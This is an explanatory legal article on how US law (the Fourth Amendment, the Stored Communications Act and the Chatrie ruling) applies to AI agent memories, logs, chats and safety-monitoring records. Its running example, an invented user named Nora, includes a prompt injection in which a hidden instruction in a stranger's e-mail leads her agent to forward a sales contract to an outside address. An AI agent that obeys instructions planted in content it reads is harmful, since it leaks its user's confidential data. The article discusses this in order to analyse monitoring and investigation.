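# Legal Privacy of AI Agent Memories and Logs, and Its Tension with Safety Monitoring

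## What AI services record and which laws could protect it

The legal privacy of AI records concerns who may read what an AI service stores about its users. The company that runs the service (the provider) keeps users' questions and the answers they received, often for years. It may also keep notes about each user and a step-by-step record of what its software did for that user. Providers keep and read some of this material to catch misuse. Police, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits also want it, and most of the law governing their access is older than the technology. In the United States, that law comes mainly from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986.

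AI services record more than they used to because they have expanded from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks in several steps, using other programs along the way. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a think-tank brief, describes the usual parts of an agent: a language model that interprets the request, an orchestrator that plans and orders the steps, connections to outside tools such as calendars and databases, credentials for logging in to those tools, and a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Older apps mostly did not share their data, but an agent moves data between apps and has to read it in plain text. The encryption that protects a message on its way to the user therefore no longer protects it once the agent has opened it.

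### A week of e-mail and travel

The example from here on is an invented user, Nora, a sales manager in Chicago who pays for a personal account with an AI provider. On Monday she connects her email and calendar to an agent, uploads a scan of her passport, and tells the agent to answer routine email and arrange a trip to Toronto. For the rest of the week the agent reads each message as it arrives. It looks for flights on an airline's website, where Nora signs in herself, and buys a ticket after she confirms. It infers from her calendar that she sees a cardiologist every other Friday, and it stores the inference to keep those days free.

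On Wednesday a stranger sends her an e-mail with a hidden instruction for her agent to forward her latest sales contract to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it, to turn the agent against its user. The agent forwards the contract, and a minute later the provider's automated safety check flags the session.

Products on sale already work much like this. OpenAI introduced "dots" on 29 September 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer, that keep working between conversations. A related agent, ChatGPT Work, can start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Its browser runs on a remote machine, and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, lists finding flights as a typical task. The browser pauses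 for the user to sign in, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it makes a booking or a payment.

Nora's week leaves the following records.

| Record | What it holds in Nora's case | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Her instructions, the agent's replies, its drafts of e-mails | Provider's servers; the app may also keep chat titles on her computer |
| Uploaded files | The passport scan | Provider's servers, with the original on her computer |
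| Agent memory | "Prefers aisle seats"; "sees a cardiologist on alternate Fridays" | Provider's servers, partly in a separate store from the chats |
| Agent log | The time of each mailbox search, page visit, form entry and sent message | Provider's servers; also the employer's systems if this were a work account |
| Browser data | Cookies and the open session with the airline | The remote computer that the provider runs |
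| Model reasoning | The text the model generated before it forwarded the contract | Provider's servers, if the provider keeps it |
| Safety-classifier flags | A score marking Wednesday's session as suspicious | Provider's servers |
| Account and billing data | Name, e-mail address, times and places of sign-in, payments | Provider's servers; an app store if she subscribed through one |

The airline and her e-mail host hold copies of their own, as they would if Nora had done everything by hand.

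Settings that sound local can still send data to the provider. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, attaching a file to a regular chat uploads it, and a screenshot can begin uploading before the user sends the message. ChatGPT Work can run on the user's own computer, but OpenAI warns that it may still store messages and task context in the cloud.

A work account adds a third place where records can be kept. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), written for business customers, lists what OpenAI logs when an agent runs inside a customer's organisation: the start, completion or failure of each run, the messages the agent wrote, each request to a connected app, and each time the agent read, wrote or deleted a memory. Nearly every event reaches the log within half an hour. Customers can export the logs as files that nobody can alter afterwards, and load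 them into their security systems or the software that lawyers use to gather evidence. OpenAI's deletion schedule does not apply to these copies. If Nora's employer had supplied her account, a log of her week could remain in its archive long after she had cleared her history.

Agent memory differs from a transcript because much of it is inferred. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes memories as discrete conclusions about the user, which the system stores in ordinary language and gives the agent as context for later requests. It compares the agent to a longtime executive assistant who knows things the employer never set out to tell. Nora never typed the word "cardiologist", but the agent took it from a calendar entry and stored a short, searchable sentence about her health.

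Such a sentence is also harder to remove than a chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that it stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from. Deleting a chat may therefore leave the memory in place. To remove a fact fully, a user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any file that contains the fact, and disconnect any app that could supply it again. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the fact less likely to come up in later answers but does not delete the source.

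The providers' documents give the least detail about model reasoning, or chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models generate before they answer or act. This text could be the best clue to why Nora's agent obeyed a stranger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product the company has since withdrawn, stated that business customers' compliance logs would include conversations but not individual actions or reasoning. The newer workspace agents log far more of the actions. OpenAI's list of logged events still does not mention reasoning, although the company also offers customers "traces for every run".

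### How long providers keep the records

The retention period is how long a provider keeps a record before deleting it. For an ordinary consumer chat, it lasts until the user deletes the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep the chat longer if it has already removed the chat's link to the account, or if security or legal obligations require it. Temporary chats don't enter the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Files can outlast the chat they were shared in. If Nora's passport scan went into her file library, deleting the chat may not delete the scan.

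Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for deleted conversations with its Claude models. If users let the company train on their chats, it can keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. Anthropic also keeps data for five years when a user sends feedback on an answer, which includes pressing the thumbs-up button.

When businesses connect their own software to a model through an API, their data is automatically deleted by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer has agreed to different terms, the law requires longer storage, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API use for up to 30 days by default, and those logs may contain prompts and responses as well as how classifiers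 labeled them.

These periods are much longer when Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy. The company then keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, for both consumers and businesses. A score can therefore remain on file for five years after the conversation is deleted. Someone who opened a file like Nora's in the fourth year might see that a classifier had flagged her, but find no conversation to show that she was the victim of the attack.

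Retention practice for agents is less settled. OpenAI allowed itself 90 days to remove deleted chats and browser screenshots from its withdrawn agent, three times the period for ordinary chats. It gives no deletion period for the cloud browser that replaced the agent, and states that information from websites follows the user's data-control settings.

### Who wants to read them

The provider's safety staff usually see a record before any outsider does. They carry out misuse monitoring, which is the automated and human review of use to find harmful or forbidden activity. For the withdrawn agent, OpenAI said authorised staff and contractors could open a user's content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. Privacy settings do not prevent all of this, since OpenAI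 may still make limited use of context for safety in "rare, high-risk situations" after a ChatGPT user disables memory.

Incident investigators, who may work for the provider, a business customer or an outside body, need the agent log in time order. An e-mail from Nora's account looks the same to its recipient whether it was sent by Nora, her agent or a thief with her password. Investigators can tell these cases apart only from the log, which can show that the agent opened the stranger's message and then called the tool that sends mail.

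Governments want the records as evidence of crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the offences in which investigators have sought or used chatbot histories. In the prosecution over the Lachman and Palisades fires, the government alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. In a vandalism case, police read the suspect's ChatGPT conversations on a phone they had seized, after the suspect gave them the passcode and consented to a search, so they did not need to obtain the records from the provider.

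Parties to a civil suit can demand documents relevant to the dispute. If the customer named in Nora's leaked contract sued her employer, the customer's lawyers would ask for the agent's log of that Wednesday, and perhaps for much else. A lawsuit can also stop deletion. After a court order in The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the company told users that its 30-day deletion schedule does not apply when the law requires it to keep a chat.

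### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on a protected place to obtain information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society recognises as reasonable. The reasonable expectation of privacy test matters for data on a company's servers, because officials can obtain that data without entering anyone's home. A search ordinarily requires a warrant.

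A judge issues a warrant after investigators show probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe the place they will search and the things they will take. A subpoena, which is a formal demand for documents or testimony, is much easier to get. A grand jury, a government agency or a lawyer in a civil case can usually issue one without first showing a judge probable cause. Some statutes add an intermediate court order, which requires a judge to find more than relevance but less than probable cause.

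Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no Fourth Amendment claim to information they voluntarily give to another person or a company. The reasoning is that they take the risk that the recipient will pass it to the government.

If courts read the doctrine broadly, Nora would have no constitutional protection for any record in the table that her provider holds. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It refused to extend the doctrine to months of mobile-phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and narrowed it again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

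The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not apply when a provider scans its own servers on its own initiative, which lawyers call a private search. The provider's contract with the user, the promises in its privacy policy, and any applicable statutes still limit what it can do.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the SCA as part of a larger law on electronic privacy because it doubted that the Constitution would protect data stored on other people's computers. The Senate committee warned in its report that such data "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection" because a third-party operator controls it. The SCA provides some of the missing protection and specifies what the police must obtain to access the data.

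The Stored Communications Act applies to two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive electronic communications, as an e-mail or telephone company does. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing, which today describes much of cloud computing. Nora's e-mail host clearly fits the first definition. It is an open question whether a chatbot or agent provider fits either one, and the rules below do not apply to a provider that fits neither.

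Section 2702 restricts voluntary disclosure by prohibiting covered services that are open to the public from divulging the content of users' communications, with some exceptions. A service may disclose content if, for example, the user consents, the service believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury, or disclosure is necessary to protect the service's own rights or property. There is no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts have generally refused to let litigants use them to get content directly from a covered service, and litigants have to seek it from the user instead. The rules are looser for non-content records, which are data about a communication such as names, times and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device's connection to the internet). A service may give these records to private parties, but not freely to the government.

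Section 2703 deals with compelled disclosure to the government, and the process it requires rises with the sensitivity of the record:

- For basic subscriber data such as name, address, session times and means of payment, a subpoena is enough.
- For other non-content records, investigators need at least a court order, which rests on "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
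- For content, they ordinarily get a warrant, although the 1986 text allows weaker process for some older messages.

A single line of an agent log may hold both content and non-content records. When Nora's agent searched her mailbox, for example, the same line may have recorded the words it searched for, which look like content, and the time of the search, which looks like a non-content record.

None of this stops the provider's own staff from accessing stored communications. Section 2701 of the SCA makes it a crime to access them without authorisation, but exempts access authorised by the service itself. The SCA therefore does little to restrict misuse monitoring until the provider wants to share its findings with others.

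### The tension with safety monitoring

Prosecutors and litigants can demand the records that a provider keeps for safety, but without those records no one can investigate what went wrong. If Nora's provider stored nothing, her cardiology appointments would be safe from her opponents in court, but no one could prove that a stranger's e-mail had set off the leak. Frazier and Joseph argue for shorter memories because the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal them. Longer retention also lets an investigator connect events that looked harmless individually.

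In 2026, Anthropic launched its strongest models, among them Claude Fable 5, on the condition that it would keep customers' data for 30 days. This ruled out zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores nothing after answering. The company argued that sophisticated misuse shows up only across many requests, sessions and accounts. It had seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, and such cases were hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. Banks, hospitals and law firms said they could not use the models on those terms, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that less than three months after the launch, the company offered eligible customers the newer Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while it prepared a system that would keep the monitoring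 data in the customer's own cloud storage.

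## Chatrie v. United States: the Supreme Court narrows the third-party doctrine

The third-party doctrine comes from two 1970s cases about records that businesses made while serving customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government obtained a depositor's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a subscriber dialled on a landline, which he had to give the telephone company to make his calls.

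The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) makes it much harder to defend a reading of these cases broad enough to leave all of Nora's records unprotected. *Chatrie* was about phone location records and the justices did not discuss AI, but the majority's reasoning applies beyond the holding.

### From bank records to phone location

E-mail raised the problem early because a company stores every message. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of e-mails that a commercial provider stores (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). The government therefore needs a warrant to compel that content, and the SCA is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows access without one. *Warshak* binds only the federal courts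 in the Sixth Circuit, and the Supreme Court has never decided a similar e-mail case.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether the doctrine applied to cell-site records, which show which antennas a phone connected to and when, and so roughly where its owner was. Police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's records from his wireless carriers using the SCA's intermediate court order rather than a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of the records was a search.

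The Court gave two reasons why *Miller* and *Smith* did not settle the matter. First, phone location data is more revealing. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and the carrier's records let police reconstruct anyone's movements long afterwards. Second, the Court did not regard owners as truly volunteering the data, because people can hardly live without a phone, and a phone creates location records whenever it is in use.

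The Court described its ruling in *Carpenter* as narrow and did not decide whether police could take less than seven days of data without a warrant. Lower courts had to decide how far the ruling reached. Burdette (2026), in *Post-Carpenter Confusion to Post-Chatrie Clarity*, counts more than two thousand citations of *Carpenter* in under a decade. At least some federal courts were reluctant to extend it to other digital records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Courts split, for instance, over "tower dumps", lists of every phone that connected to a particular antenna around the time of a crime.

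### The robbery in Midlothian

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. The police could find out nothing more, so in June they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant. Such a warrant orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a boundary the police draw on a map. Their warrant went to Google and covered a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

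Google could answer because of a service called Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. More than 500 million people had switched it on. The search went in three steps:

- Google gave the police anonymised positions for the 19 users whose phones had been inside the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m.
- The police chose nine of the 19, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the circle, still without names.
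- The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. After a grand jury charged him, he asked the trial court to exclude the location data. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a warrant later ruled invalid. A panel of the Fourth Circuit then ruled that no search had occurred, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court reheard the case, split seven to seven on that question, and affirmed the result in a single sentence.

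### Why the majority found a search

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, found Location History more intrusive than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, on average 101 times a day. Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, and it commonly takes 720 readings a day. It can also estimate which floor of a building a phone is on. The police can query it for any place, including a private home or a protest march, without having decided in advance to watch that place.

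The most important passage for AI records concerns whose data this is. Kagan observed that Google's users consult their Location History to remember a restaurant or when they visited a friend, and can edit it, whereas most phone users don't know cell-site records exist and would never try to retrieve them. She called Location History a "personal journal" and likened it to e-mails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" although Google stores them.

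The government mainly argued that two hours of location data are too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that one trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that police with access to a complete database will pick the hours that interest them. She also rejected a minimum amount, because an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz v. United States*, the 1967 wiretap case behind the reasonable-expectation test, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A time limit would also be hard to apply. She asked whether police who could have six hours of data without a warrant could request the hours from 6 a.m. to noon and then those from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

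The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that carrying a phone may be unavoidable, but that Location History was an "optional add-on" that only about a third of Google's account holders had enabled. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn the service on and warns Android users that their devices will not "work correctly" without it. Google does not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it will record their position.

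Kagan also questioned the government's proposed rule. At oral argument, the government had suggested that the case would be much closer if 80 per cent of active account holders used the service. Kagan asked what would happen to users' rights if a feature lost its popularity, or if nearly everyone in one age group used it and few others did. Sending a message through Gmail or adding a calendar entry also takes a deliberate act beyond switching on the phone, so the government's approach would protect little of what people do on their phones. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

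Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who had filed a brief on the government's side, called the opinion surprising. In *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* (2026), he suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), drew three separate limits on the third-party doctrine from the opinion. The doctrine may not apply to data that forms an exhaustive record of someone's life, data that people give up by using something indispensable, or data that they regard as their own. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law, but they would cover little of what technology companies hold if courts treat each of Solove's limits as sufficient on its own.

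### The other opinions, and what went back to the lower court

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but wanted to abandon the reasonable-expectation test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He would instead ask whether the government searched any of the "persons, houses, papers, and effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. He counted Location History among Chatrie's effects, or personal property, because Google's agreement called it the user's information and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch reasoned that Chatrie kept his property when he let Google store and use it, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car. He also concluded that the search began when the police made Google look through the data, before an officer had read any of it.

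Solove doubts that people have the property rights in their data that Gorsuch assumes. By contrast, MS Now's *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy — but only to a point* faults the majority because it "gestured at ownership without resting on it". The article prefers a common-law approach that takes contracts with service providers seriously. Under that approach, a user's protection could depend on whether the contract gives the user control over a record or reserves it to the company.

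Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, applied *Miller* directly. Chatrie had given Google his location in exchange for a service. Google used the data for its own business, including targeted advertising, and told users that it might share the data with law enforcement. In a passage that no other justice joined, Alito imagined a travel agency that keeps a detailed record of a customer's trips and uses it to develop its business. He argued that through most of the 19th century, the customer could not have objected if a grand jury had subpoenaed that record. He also asked whether police would now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine still covers all of these, but he expected the Court's ruling to extend beyond location data over time.

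Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito's argument about the third-party doctrine but not his historical account. She wrote that she had "no quarrel with *Carpenter*" and that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case, since the good-faith exception would probably decide it anyway.

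The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It told the Fourth Circuit to examine probable cause and particularity at each of the three steps, and the Fourth Circuit may also reconsider the good-faith exception. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps unlawful. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt" to narrow the list and gave no criteria for doing so. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users, then cut the list to nine because Google insisted. The data on those nine still showed three people traveling to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

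Other courts and lawyers have proposed very different standards. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer it. At the Supreme Court's hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested asking whether there was probable cause to think that everyone inside the boundary would be a suspect or a witness (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*). The choice of standard will also affect demands to identify the users who typed a particular AI prompt.

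The Fourth Circuit has not yet decided the remanded case. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors asked the court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* reported on 20 October 2026 that the court had scheduled argument.

### What Nora wrote and uploaded

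No known ruling applies *Chatrie* to AI records. Two weeks after the decision, Suarez and Mieczkowski found no controlling answer from the Supreme Court on whether the Fourth Amendment protects prompts. The Congressional Research Service's survey of the case law, updated on 15 September 2026, describes no ruling that applies *Chatrie* to AI records and says it is uncertain whether the decision covers even search-engine queries.

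This may be partly because investigators tend to get warrants for chats anyway. In *United States v. Kim*, a Manhattan federal judge refused in June 2026 to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. Because the prosecutors had a warrant, the judge did not have to decide whether they needed one. Any account of how *Carpenter*'s two questions apply to Nora's records is therefore a prediction.

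Her prompts and uploaded files have the best claim to protection. The passport scan is a document, and her instructions for answering e-mail are close to being e-mail. Suarez and Mieczkowski add that a search query is a few words long, whereas a prompt is often a paragraph in which someone reasons aloud and discloses a motive. Before the ruling, speakers on a panel that the law firm Perkins Coie wrote up argued that *Carpenter* favours protecting chatbot conversations because they are comprehensive and sensitive.

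The agent's replies should get the same treatment as the prompts, since a reader can usually work out the question from the answer. The messages and calendar entries the agent read for Nora are also among the things the majority named. It would be odd for them to lose protection because a second company now holds a copy.

If a chat history is protected at all, the police could not avoid that protection by asking for only one day of it, because the majority rejected the idea that protection requires a minimum amount of data.

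### What the model inferred

The note that Nora "sees a cardiologist on alternate Fridays" is different because she never gave it to anyone; the agent derived it from her calendar. *Miller* depends on a customer choosing to reveal something and accepting the risk, and that reasoning applies poorly when the customer may not know that the statement exists. The note is also revealing. Kagan cited visits to doctors as an example of what a location record can disclose, and here the police would not have to infer the reason for the visits.

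A prosecutor could answer that the inference is the company's own work. Alito made a similar argument about Google, which had sent the police a spreadsheet of facts it had extracted from its files. Even if Chatrie owned the files, Alito wrote, he did not own historical facts about his movements. By the same reasoning, Nora would own her calendar but not a company's conclusion that she has a heart condition.

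The majority's treatment of Location History weakens that answer, because Location History consists of inferences too. Google estimated Chatrie's position from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons, cell sites and satellite signals, and the Congressional Research Service notes that each estimate came with a measure of Google's confidence in it. The majority still protected the result and called it the user's own. An inference can also be wrong, for instance if the Friday appointments belong to Nora's father and she only drives him there. The error would not change whether obtaining the inference was a search, since Kagan wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds".

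Whether an inference is protected may depend on whether the user can see it. Nora can read and delete her saved memories, so they resemble the journal that the majority described and would probably count as her property under Gorsuch's test. If the provider also kept a profile of her that she could not see, her privacy claim would rest mainly on how revealing the profile was.

### What the provider's systems recorded

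One objection to protecting agent logs is that some records belong to the company in every ordinary sense. Nora did not write the log, may never see it and cannot correct it, and the provider needs it to run the service. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, filed before the ruling, Kerr (2026) accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers" but argued that Chatrie probably lacked the control over his records needed for such a right. Nora has less control over her agent log than Chatrie had over his Location History.

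But the cell-site records in *Carpenter* were business records too. Carriers made them for purposes such as finding weak spots in their networks, and the Court still protected them because they were so revealing and because phone users could not avoid creating them. As with those records, software adds time-stamped lines to an agent log automatically, and an investigator can search them long after the event. The log of Nora's week would show whom the agent wrote to for her, what it looked for in her mailbox and which pages it opened.

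This reply works only for lines that reveal something about Nora. The length of a tool call or a server error code reveals almost nothing about her, and a court could reasonably treat such data as the company's. The log might then be only partly protected, and someone would have to separate the protected parts from the rest, sometimes within a single line, before the police received it.

Model reasoning and classifier flags are also outside Nora's control, but they differ in how much they disclose. The model's reasoning before it forwarded the contract may repeat parts of the contract and the stranger's e-mail. A court that protected the contract in Nora's mailbox would have little reason to leave a paraphrase of it unprotected. The flag on Wednesday's session is a number that the provider produced for its own safety work, and by itself it shows only that the session looked suspicious. A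 score for a named category, such as self-harm, would disclose much more and have a stronger claim to protection.

The browser data divides in a similar way. The cookies and open session could expose Nora's bookings with the airline. The list of pages the agent visited resembles the search history that Alito would keep under the third-party doctrine.

Her account and billing data has the weakest claim to protection. Payments fall under *Miller*, and a name or sign-in time resembles the routine business information in *Miller* and *Smith*. The status of a long series of IP addresses is less clear, since it may show roughly where she was each day. If the provider's app also recorded her phone's position, *Chatrie*'s holding would cover that record.

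### Arguments for confining the ruling

A lower court could decline to apply *Chatrie* to chats because the majority framed its holding in terms of cell-phone location. Suarez and Mieczkowski concede this and tell lawyers to combine *Chatrie* with *Warshak*, which concerned the content of messages. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale considers the reasoning broader than the holding. It predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as their own, or the more it reveals about their activities.

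Kagan's argument supports that prediction. She explained why location records deserve protection by comparing them with e-mails and documents, which makes sense only if those deserve protection too. But the Court did not need to rule on e-mails to decide Chatrie's case, so a reluctant judge could treat the passage as non-binding.

The argument that a chatbot provider is the recipient of the message is harder to answer. An e-mail host carries a message between two other people. When Nora asks the agent to find a flight, nobody else is at the other end, and she wants the provider's system to read and use what she sends. Her agent does much the same work as the travel agency in Alito's hypothetical. Laperruque and Ringrose read *Chatrie* as setting a test of whether the user shared the data for the company's own control and use, or the company was only a steward. A prosecutor could argue that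 an AI provider is more than a steward, because it cannot answer without using the data.

The best reply is that Google used Chatrie's data too. It turned the readings into a timeline of past trips, live commute updates and recommendations based on usual movements, and also used them for its own purposes, such as improving its apps. None of this defeated the claim to privacy, because the user wanted the service but did not, in the ordinary sense, want a company to learn where they had been. Nora likewise wants a flight but does not want anyone at the provider to know about her cardiologist.

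The SCA offers some support by analogy. Surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue that a prompt counts as the "contents" of a communication under the statute even if no second person receives it (Stanford CIS, 2026). That argument would help Nora only under the statute, and only if the statute covers her provider.

Review by the provider's employees complicates the reply. *Miller* relied partly on bank staff seeing the records in the ordinary course of business, and safety staff may read Nora's session after Wednesday's flag. If their review counted as exposure, every improvement in misuse monitoring would reduce users' constitutional privacy. *Chatrie* suggests it would not count, since Google's right to use the data and its warning about law enforcement did not defeat the claim. But the majority did not discuss human review, and a provider's terms can be much more explicit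 than Google's were, a problem that came up in *United States v. Heppner*.

Prosecutors can also argue that chatbots, unlike phones, are not a necessity. The closest authority for this is *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania case decided before *Chatrie*, in which police had asked Google who searched for a rape victim's address. According to the Congressional Research Service, the opinion concluded that the average user has no expectation of privacy in general, unprotected internet searches. Its reasoning was that phone users cannot avoid leaving a trail, but internet users can telephone a restaurant or do research in a library instead, so pressing "Enter" is a voluntary choice to send data to a third party. Nora made several similar choices when she connected her mailbox and calendar and uploaded her passport.

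*Kurtz* is difficult to reconcile with *Chatrie*. In *Chatrie*, the Court protected a service that most account holders had not enabled, and it refused to decide app by app which features people can live without. It should therefore matter little that someone could have booked a flight by telephone. Still, the majority wrote about smartphones and the ordinary things people do with them, and a court could doubt that handing a mailbox to an agent is ordinary yet. Both sides also face Solove's objection that bank accounts and telephones were indispensable in the 1970s too, yet the Court gave their users no protection. If he is right, indispensability alone cannot explain the results, and courts will have to rely more on how revealing a record is and whether it is the user's own.

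### What a warrant rule would cost investigators

Requiring a warrant for the text of chats may not hinder the police much. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that investigators already appeared to be seeking warrants for some chatbot data under the SCA. Solove cites a study in which judges approved warrants in 98 per cent of reviews, with a median review time of three minutes. He takes this as evidence that warrants protect people too little, but it also suggests that police with a reasonable case would seldom lose access.

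The rule would matter more for agent logs. Suppose detectives believe someone used an agent to send hidden instructions to hundreds of people like Nora, and they suspect one account with the same provider. If the SCA covers that provider, they could now use an intermediate court order to get the non-content lines of the log, such as the times the agent sent mail. If *Chatrie* protects those lines, the detectives would need probable cause, which they may be able to find only in the log itself, so some investigations would end for lack of it.

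Other kinds of access would change less. The provider's staff could still read the flagged session, and Nora, as the victim, could consent to a police search of her own account. The majority also said its decision does not call into doubt warrantless searches in emergencies. The decision did not address data that agencies buy. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment should make no constitutional difference, but they expect the government to keep buying sensitive data from brokers until Congress stops it.

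A company can't turn over records it no longer has, even under a valid warrant. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

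## The 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user: what the government must show

In September 2025 federal investigators in Maine obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a man they knew only by an online username. They suspected him of running several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. An undercover federal agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with him, and he told the agent that he used ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts with all or part of ChatGPT's answers. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, reports that OpenAI complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and that the government has arrested a suspect.

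Neither prompt had anything to do with the sites. In one, the man asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The other concerned a long poem, which heise online's *Precedent* describes as verses in "Trump style" about his love for the song "Y.M.C.A." The warrant identified the account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which the man had entered around 18 April 2025, and by ChatGPT's answers.

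According to heise online and the Congressional Research Service, the government demanded:

- the names and addresses linked to the account
- the account credentials
- session histories and IP addresses
- payment data
- the user's other conversations with ChatGPT

The investigators had to show probable cause connecting a crime with an account they could not name. They did so with the undercover chats, in which the man who ran the sites said he had written the prompts. Records about whoever wrote the prompts would therefore probably reveal who ran the sites. The investigators also had to describe the account precisely enough for OpenAI to identify it. Several people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but a language model rarely gives the same long answer twice, and Pfefferkorn thinks the two lengthy answers made a mistaken match very unlikely.

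The demand for his other conversations is harder to justify on the same facts. A name and a payment record would identify him, but the investigators needed further reason to think the rest of his chats held evidence.

### Targeted and reverse searches

In a targeted search, the police name a person or an account and ask for that person's records. In a reverse search, they start from a place, a search term or a prompt and ask the company which users match it. The Maine warrant was a reverse search in this sense, and heise online calls it the first documented one for AI prompts. But Suarez and Mieczkowski class it as targeted because the government was after one suspect. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited to one user but expects later ones to be broader.

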